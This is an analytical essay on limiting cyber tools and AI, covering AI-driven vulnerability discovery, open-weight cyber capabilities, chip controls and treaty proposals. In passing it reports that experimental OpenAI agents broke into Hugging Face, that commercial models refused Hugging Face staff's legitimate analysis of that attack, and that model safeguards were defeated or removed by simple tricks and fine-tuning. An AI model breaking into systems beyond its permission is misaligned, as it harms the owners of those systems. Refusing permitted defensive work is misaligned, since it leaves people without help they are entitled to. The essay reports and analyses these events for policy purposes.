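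The result harmed nobody, since HAWK was not in use and its larger keys remain impractical to break. The $100,000 figure also excludes salaries. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, so the attack took less human skill than it once would have. Checking such results can take longer than finding them. In the same project, the model took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

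Ordinary software flaws cost much less to find. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of publicly available models on one critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint sells AI security testing, and its staff knew there was a flaw to find, which an attacker would not know. Still, a tenfold fall in the cost of the same task in two months is hard to dismiss.

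AI also helps to turn flaws into working exploits. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used AI to build an exploit chain from three Chrome flaws in six days. Google has since fixed all three. If work like this becomes routine, the price of chains should fall too. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) argues that a secret flaw in software that AI now searches is already worth less than a true zero-day, because somebody else may soon find it. A government that expects its exploits to stop working soon has less reason to hoard them, but more reason to use them quickly.

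Attackers have also begun to spend less on campaigns. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The attackers combined software built for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, these tools work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change.

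Defenders can buy the same cheap searches. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of Linux, the operating system that most servers run, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. When Richard Horne, the agency's head, cited that figure on 3 November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The statement three weeks later is consistent with this, because it described faster attacks on old weaknesses. David Chismon, who co-wrote the statement, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

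Software makers usually keep a flaw quiet while they fix it, which protects users only if others can't rediscover it from a rumour. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who found that an AI agent could locate a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public patch.

### Five attempts at restraint

States have made several attempts to limit cyber tools or their use. None of them restricts what a government may possess.

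| Measure | Binding on states? | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar intrusion controls (2013, revised 2017) | No, but members apply them through national law | Exports |
| UN norms of state behaviour (2015) | No | Use |
| US–China pledge (2015) | No | Theft of business secrets for commercial gain |
| Pall Mall code of practice (2025) | No | Sale, and governments' purchase and use |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (adopted 2024) | Yes, for parties once in force | Crimes by individuals and companies |

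In December 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software" to their export lists, along with controls on equipment for mass surveillance of internet traffic. The intrusion controls covered the systems that create, deliver and operate such software, but not the software itself, so that users would not need a licence to carry an infected laptop abroad. They also covered the technology for developing it, which alarmed security researchers, who often send details of a flaw to a software maker in another country. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, it received hundreds of mostly hostile comments. The United States sought changes from the other members, and in December 2017 they exempted the disclosure of flaws and the response to attacks. American rules based on the revised text took effect in 2022.

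The controls have had some effect on companies. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan firm whose leaked files had shown sales to repressive governments. Israel, which is not a member but bases its lists on Wassenaar's, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments, some of which used it against journalists and dissidents. Licensing restrains only the sales that the licensing government wants to stop. Changing the lists requires consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that other countries accuse Russia of blocking updates.

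The UN norms date from July 2015, when experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary rules for peacetime. For instance, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or attack its emergency response teams. The experts also asked states to try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and to encourage people to report flaws. That December the General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms.

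In December 2015, within days of the UN General Assembly endorsing voluntary norms that included one against damaging critical infrastructure, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence for this and for the 2017 NotPetya malware attack, and Russia denied both. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained footholds in US energy, water and transport networks, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the report is right, the hackers may not have broken the norm, which covers damage to infrastructure but does not mention gaining access to prepare for it. Other governments may have refrained from attacks because of the norms, but nobody outside those governments would know.

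A further expert group failed to agree in 2017, but all UN members endorsed the norms again in 2021. In July 2025 they agreed to replace their temporary working groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was to begin work in 2026. It decides by consensus and has no power to investigate an attack.

The US–China pledge is easier to assess because it was narrower. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. The security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it believed to be based in China, counted about 60 intrusions in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge, and FireEye also credited Chinese military reforms,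 American indictments and public exposure. Some groups may have become harder to detect. By late 2018, with the two countries in a trade war, American officials were openly saying that China had broken its promise.

The cost of hacking explains little of this. It did not rise in 2014 or fall suddenly in 2018, but relations between the two governments changed a great deal. The pledge worked, to the extent that it did, because victims could detect some of the thefts and the United States had threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit.

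The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024, deals with companies that sell hacking tools and services. In Paris in April 2025, more than twenty governments supported a voluntary code of practice, pledging to control exports, buy only from responsible vendors and oversee their own agencies' use of the tools. Israel, home to several of the best-known vendors, was not among the initial supporters. Evidence of compliance is thin, partly because governments keep their purchases secret. Italy backed the process from the start, but in 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the country's intelligence services had used spyware from the Israeli-founded company Paragon on activists who helped migrants. The committee considered this lawful.

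The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the only one of the five that mentions possession. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. It takes effect after 40 ratifications. Parties must make it a crime to produce, sell or hold a hacking tool with intent to commit an offence, and the text protects authorised testing. The offence depends on intent because criminals and security testers often use the same software. The treaty is aimed at offenders whom governments want to prosecute and does not limit governments' own arsenals.

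### Possession limits when tools were expensive

States could have tried to ban possession earlier, when few of them could mount a serious cyber operation. Russia raised the subject at the UN in 1998. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would promise not to spread "information weapons". Western governments rejected the approach because they suspected that Russia and China wanted to treat unwelcome news as a weapon, and because the United States had the most advanced tools to lose. States never began negotiating a ban on possession.

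Such a ban would have been impractical even with goodwill. Stuxnet took a great deal of money and skill to build, but its code was as hard for outsiders to see as a flaw that costs $4.24 to find. Declaring the code would have made it useless in 2010, as it would today. States could not limit possession even when the best tools were expensive and rare, so the later fall in cost cannot explain their failure.

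Defenders of the cost rule can reasonably reply that cyber tools have always been free to copy, so their unit cost was never high and the level version of the rule predicts this failure. But free copying matters here because it makes counting pointless, and an expensive weapon that was equally easy to hide would raise most of the same problems. The costs of cyber tools also differ by a factor of a million or more, and governments have not agreed to give up either the cheap ones or the expensive ones.

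Cost does affect controls on sale. Wassenaar members and the Pall Mall governments can regulate companies such as Hacking Team because those companies have offices, staff and invoices. Governments with money but few skilled hackers have bought from them because making equivalent tools would be harder. If AI lets those governments make the tools themselves, controls on vendors will restrain fewer of them, even if every vendor complies. The attackers whom the NCSC described in November already had little need for such vendors.

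### The pause in cryptography research

In December 2026 news organisations reported that the US government had tried to slow the discovery of flaws at its source. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account that the NSA had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, adds that Google had also paused, and that the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at significant findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) found it unclear whether all the companies had complied, and reported officials' fear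 that China could steal the results.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected. The companies announced no pause, but they had told the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

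The request resembles Meselson's advice on germ weapons, that a leading power should not do the expensive research that would make a weapon cheap for everyone else. Here the research is expensive and its result may be a few pages of mathematics, so secrecy could matter a great deal. But studying a cipher's weaknesses also helps defenders, who can replace the cipher before an enemy breaks it. The first look that the NSA reportedly wants would also add to its own store of secret flaws, regardless of its effect on everyone else's.

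Critics doubt that an American pause can restrain anyone abroad. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry out the research, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." In their statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said that the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds.

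No other state has promised anything in return, so the pause is not a restraint agreement. Its value depends on whether users can replace the vulnerable cryptography before someone else finds the same weaknesses. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and many organisations with fewer engineers will take longer.

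## Open-weight AI models, and which costs remain high

OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict access to their cryptographic findings because they had not published them. A company that releases an open-weight model can no longer do this, since users can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and nobody can recall the copies. Using AI has quickly become cheap, but building the strongest models costs more each year. Whether states can restrain open-weight models depends largely on whether an agreement relies on the cost of using AI or the cost of building the strongest models.

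### Four costs

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, keeps getting more expensive. The computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Costs rise more slowly than that because chips also improve. The most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Staying at the frontier costs far more than one run, because a company also pays for experiments and for serving its customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and this spending was growing fourfold a year.

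Reproducing an ability that another company has already demonstrated costs much less than developing it first. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.5, which had taken about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and Kimi K2.5 scored 148. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the computation would cost about $92 million for GPT-5 and $8 million for Kimi K2.5. These sums cover only the final training run, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Latecomers save money partly because other people's research shows them what works. Some also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation.

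Copying published weights costs almost nothing, even for the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, which would take a little over three hours to download on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen steeply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the price of output at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) reports the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, which is faster than the cost of electricity,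 batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. The two studies measured different things, so the lower figure does not show that the decline has slowed.

The newest open models can still be expensive to run. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. At $30,000 a chip, that would come to nearly $2 million, although a user can rent the machines or pay somebody else to run the model. By contrast, the smaller of two models that OpenAI published in 2025 runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Unit cost is close to zero for every open-weight model, but entry cost ranges from the price of a laptop for someone who uses an old model to billions of dollars for a company that wants to lead.

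### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months. The gap in cyber attack capability matters more to governments. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put it at four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

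AISI gives an open model a set of tasks, finds an earlier closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. One set contained 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also let the models attack simulated computer networks. One was a company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

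The open models were also cheaper to use. One long run against a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks had no defenders who could notice an intruder. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly understated their abilities. Its estimate also could not show how soon open models would match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

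Later models have closed part of that gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never built an exploit that let it run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for about half of the flaws.

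Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can build complete exploits without human help, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is less reliable than the best closed models, scoring 54.4 per cent on a test of exploit-building against 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* concludes that it performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI, which published Barry's analysis, combines different tests, so this does not show that the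 gap has widened since AISI's study.

### Few producers, many users

Very few companies make open-weight models near the frontier. The leaders are the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI and Google have also published weights, but not for their strongest models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

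The chokepoint argument is based on this concentration. People can misuse a published model in any country, so an agreement to police its use would need almost every government, and each would have to enforce it against individuals. An agreement about what companies may publish would need only the governments with jurisdiction over the producers, which at present are China, the United States, and perhaps a few others.

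Such an agreement would have to apply before a model's weights are released, and recent releases have left some time for that. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July, the British and American testers published their assessment on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to finish safety checks. Governments can learn a good deal about a model while one company still holds the only copy, although the testers had no power to delay either release.

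A government has far more control over a model that exists only on a company's servers than over an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which no government letter could switch off worldwide. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

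Some producers may hold back model weights without any agreement. Alibaba and Meta, both known for publishing weights, offered some of their strongest models of spring 2026 only through their own online services. Customers who can download a model for free have less reason to pay for it, but a company can decide differently with each new model.

The argument's weakness is that the number of producers depends on the cost of reproducing a model, which is falling. A rule that covered only the most expensive training runs would miss many of the models that matter. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all took less than 6 × 10²⁴. A regulator would have to test what models can do or keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more companies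 and eventually more states.

### Uranium and the centrifuge

Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons also rely on a chokepoint. The basic design of a bomb has been widely known for decades, but nobody can make one without enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent. The same plant can enrich uranium to either level, which makes enrichment dual-use.

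States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, known as safeguards. The operator of an enrichment plant declares how much uranium enters and leaves. Inspectors weigh the cylinders, take samples, and use cameras and seals to watch the plant between visits. They also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust, because a few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. The agency assumes that a state might make a bomb from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, and it tries to detect the loss of that much in time for other governments to respond.

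For several decades, the size of the plants also helped. The main method, gaseous diffusion, needed enormous buildings and as much electricity as a city. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the isotopes, uses about a fiftieth of the electricity, and a plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries for *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argued that small teams with modest resources had often built basic centrifuges without foreign help, so export controls could delay a determined state but not reliably stop it. He urged governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

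Kemp's account of supply controls fits the trend version of the cost rule, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a whole does not, because it gained members while centrifuges spread. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, and Iran secretly built a centrifuge plant with designs from a Pakistani smuggling network. But most of the states that could now enrich uranium have not tried to make weapons. Safeguards make it more likely that others will detect cheating, and many governments see little to gain from a bomb. Meselson similarly said that the limiting step for biological weapons is the decision to have them.

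Unlike uranium, an AI model can be copied. A state that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much uranium as a state that wants one, so inspectors' records of the material remain useful even after a breach. Copying a model, like copying an exploit, leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Nuclear-style safeguards could apply to training, which runs on machines that inspectors can find and count, but not to the finished weights.

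### Controls on chips

Advanced chips are the physical input to AI that most resembles enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the leading chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict exports to China.

The United States has loosened some chip controls and kept others. In January 2026, as Commey recounts, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Guidance issued in May kept an older rule that requires companies based in China to get a licence for advanced chips wherever they want to use them.

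A Chinese company could still rent computing power from a foreign data centre without importing or owning any chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it completely loses access to these data centres. This worst-case forecast was made within weeks of the rule, and even if it proves right, Moonshot would still be releasing models.

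Chip controls work better against training at the frontier than against reproduction. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. On the assumptions used above, that many chips could complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about a month, while a run the size of GPT-5's would take a year. Lamberth and Scharre are right that chip controls can tolerate some leakage, but they can tolerate less as reproduction gets cheaper.

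Epoch AI estimates that the AI laboratories of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's computing power. Most of the rest is used for ordinary commercial work, and the same chips can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector who counts chips would still need to find out how they are being used. Vaynman and Volpe expect this problem of distinguishability to hinder agreements on military AI.

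The United States also imposed its controls on chip supply unilaterally, and China did not accept them in exchange for anything. They may encourage Chinese firms to develop their own chips, as export controls encouraged some states to build their own centrifuges.

### What withholding a model achieves

Keeping a model's weights private delays other people's access to the same ability, and the benefit depends on how long the delay lasts. Commey models this delay for a rival who cannot download the weights but may still develop an equivalent model, steal one or use somebody else's. The rival succeeds at a constant rate of *a* per year, so the average wait is 1/*a* years. The value of later access is discounted at a rate *r*.

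If the developer publishes at once, the rival's access from then on is worth 1/*r* in total. If the developer withholds the model, the rival's access is worth *a*/[*r*(*a* + *r*)]. Withholding therefore removes a share

*r*/(*a* + *r*)

of the rival's access. It avoids the same share of the harm only if harm is proportional to access.

With *r* = 0.1 a year, withholding removes about 5 per cent if the rival takes six months on average (*a* = 2) and 33 per cent if it takes five years (*a* = 0.2). Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a single company's restraint seems to achieve little.

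Commey's model sums the rates of independent routes to access, so the same formula can estimate what an agreement among producers could add. Suppose four other producers would each publish an equivalent model after two years on average. Their combined rate is two a year, so the first model arrives after six months on average. If three of them agree to hold back, the average wait rises to two years, but the share of access that withholding removes rises only from 5 to 17 per cent. If the fourth joins too, theft and new producers are the only remaining routes. An agreement before release may need few parties, but it needs nearly all of them, so violators weaken it much more than they weaken a ban on a weapon that each state has to build for itself.

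These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that the harm continues forever. For cyber attacks, much of the danger may come early, before defenders have fixed the flaws that a new model can find. A short delay prevents much more harm if defenders use it to fix those flaws. If all the harm is spread evenly over the first year, with no discounting, withholding avoids 43 per cent of it, even when the rival takes only six months on average.

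Anthropic tried to use such a delay with Claude Mythos Preview by giving selected defenders access. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. If defenders take about five months on average to get the repairs installed and rivals take six months to arrive, Commey's formula gives the defenders a 56 per cent chance of finishing first.

Withholding also delays defenders who are not on the list. Commey's baseline assumes a discount rate of 0.35, and that a capable adversary finds a substitute in just over a year on average and an ordinary defender in almost a year and a half. Under these assumptions, withholding removes 27 per cent of the adversary's access and 33 per cent of the defender's. But attackers with little skill or money would have no access without a public release, and in Commey's model they get almost the full benefit of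 publication.

The model cannot show which effect dominates, because that is a question of fact. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 per cent, private control in 18 per cent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. When Commey let the assumptions vary more widely, private control was best in 32 per cent. The assumptions are illustrative, so these shares are not probabilities, but they show that there is a plausible case for each policy.

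### The case against restriction

Restrictions on open weights would hurt poorer countries the most. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, notes that only 39 countries host public cloud computing regions, and that 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Most governments could not afford to train a competitive model, but they can download one, adapt it to local languages and laws, and keep their citizens' data at home. Without open weights, they would have to rent access from a foreign company that can change its prices or cut them off, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June.

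Gomes also argues that restriction without an alternative drives people towards smuggled chips, unauthorised tools and unsupervised providers. The smuggling is well documented, but the other evidence is weaker. It includes a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people evade rules at work, but not that limits on publishing weights would make AI more dangerous.

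Gomes also argues that closed models, like open ones, are not secure. Researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can monitor or withdraw that service, whereas Z.ai can do nothing about a modified copy of GLM-5.3.

Defenders sometimes need open models too. In July 2026, when experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack. The models refused, apparently because the evidence looked like hacking. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which let them examine more than 17,000 recorded actions and keep the data inside the company. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help to stop millions. According to The Next Web's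 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Open weights were useful in this emergency, but they did not necessarily have to be public. Commey suggests that approved defenders could keep a private copy for such occasions.

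Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to leaving the strongest systems to a few companies and doubts that limits on American developers would stop anyone elsewhere from getting comparable models. That doubt is a strong argument against limits that one country adopts alone, but a much weaker one if Chinese producers accept the same limits. Companies that sell access to closed models profit when rivals cannot give theirs away, so their warnings about open weights deserve the same scrutiny as the open developers' assurances.

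A limit on only dangerous abilities would answer much of the argument made on behalf of poorer countries, which need translation, teaching and medical advice more than exploit-building. But useful and dangerous abilities develop together. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber skills emerged during its later training, and a model that is good at writing software tends to be good at breaking it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar overlap by promising members help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. Chinese companies already give poorer countries capable models for free, so those governments have little reason to support a limit unless somebody offers them a comparable substitute.

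## What governments have agreed on AI and what has been proposed

A limit on open-weight models would depend above all on China and the United States. Their presidents met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, and in July both governments joined a regional statement on open models. Neither the meetings nor the statement stops anyone from training, publishing or owning a model.

### What governments have signed

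The 21 members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum that includes China, the United States and Russia, issued their statement in Chengdu on 23 July. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) reports that the statement backs open-source models built with "strong security assurance" and encourages governments to support open-source projects. APEC commitments are voluntary, and the reported wording sets no test that a model must pass. The statement promotes a capability more than it restrains one. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 four days later, and the reported wording would not have required it to wait.

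China has its own reasons to encourage open models. In the same month it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September the two governments formally set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI) and promised a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two commitments from the Chinese side. Neither commitment is a treaty. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain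 Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A working channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either can build.

Only one outcome of the three summits would restrain anything. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced their agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first statement would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not, because it is limited to major actions. A person can also be "involved" in an attack without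 having the power to stop it.

The reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans in charge of military AI would be a use norm, but only the American side has described it. Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts. In Geneva in September 2026, American diplomats had helped to strike out a requirement for human review of targets chosen by AI.

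A few binding rules exist. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence and does not limit how capable a model may be.

### What a treaty could limit

Researchers, not governments, have written the detailed proposals for limiting AI. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns superhuman AI could cause human extinction, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips were running. Training the AI model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the upper limit, so the draft would forbid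 training that companies already do.

Other proposals would limit the publication of weights or particular uses of AI. The table compares the three approaches.

| What states would restrain | Parties needed | How others could check | Effect as an ability needs less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | States with large clusters of advanced chips | Chip records, inspection of data centres, checks on what the chips run | A fixed threshold allows stronger models; a falling one covers more sites |
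| Publishing the weights of dangerous models | States where the producers are based | Tests before release; publication itself is visible | More companies in more states can produce such a model |
| Specified uses, such as strikes without a human decision | States whose armed forces use AI, though two rivals can start | Very little from outside; perhaps shared procedures and records | The rule still applies, but more forces and armed groups can break it |

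Publishing a model's weights is easy to detect because the file is meant for everybody. But once the weights are out, nobody can recall the copies, and a government could pass off a deliberate release as a theft. An agreement about weights would therefore have to rely on testing before release, by testers whom other governments trust.

A rule about how AI is used, such as one requiring an officer to approve each target, is hard to verify because someone watching a missile land cannot see whether anyone did. States could keep records of each decision, but showing them to a rival would reveal how their forces choose targets. Coe and Vaynman found that governments refuse inspection when it would disclose this kind of information.

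### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

States could cap every training run at 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The cap would keep models from gaining the abilities that worry governments only as long as those abilities take more computation than that to train.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance was falling, using language models released between 2012 and 2023. It halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If the halving time is *h* months, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take

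*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

operations after *t* months.

GPT-5's training run used an estimated 6.6 times the compute the cap allows. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a developer could train an equally capable model within the cap after about 22 months. The range of estimates for the halving time puts the delay at 14 to 38 months.

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 within six months, faster than the 2024 estimate implied, and its training run would have fitted under the cap. One pair of models cannot establish a rate, and Moonshot may have learned from stronger models, which would be scarcer under a worldwide cap. Still, the comparison gives no reason to think the 2024 estimate is too fast.

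If the computation needed to train a given model halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 over five years. A training run exactly at the cap would then produce a model that would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations to train today, 27 times as many as GPT-5 took. The reduction would be about 20-fold with the slowest halving time in the range and about 4,100-fold with the fastest, so the parties could hardly know in advance what they were permitting.

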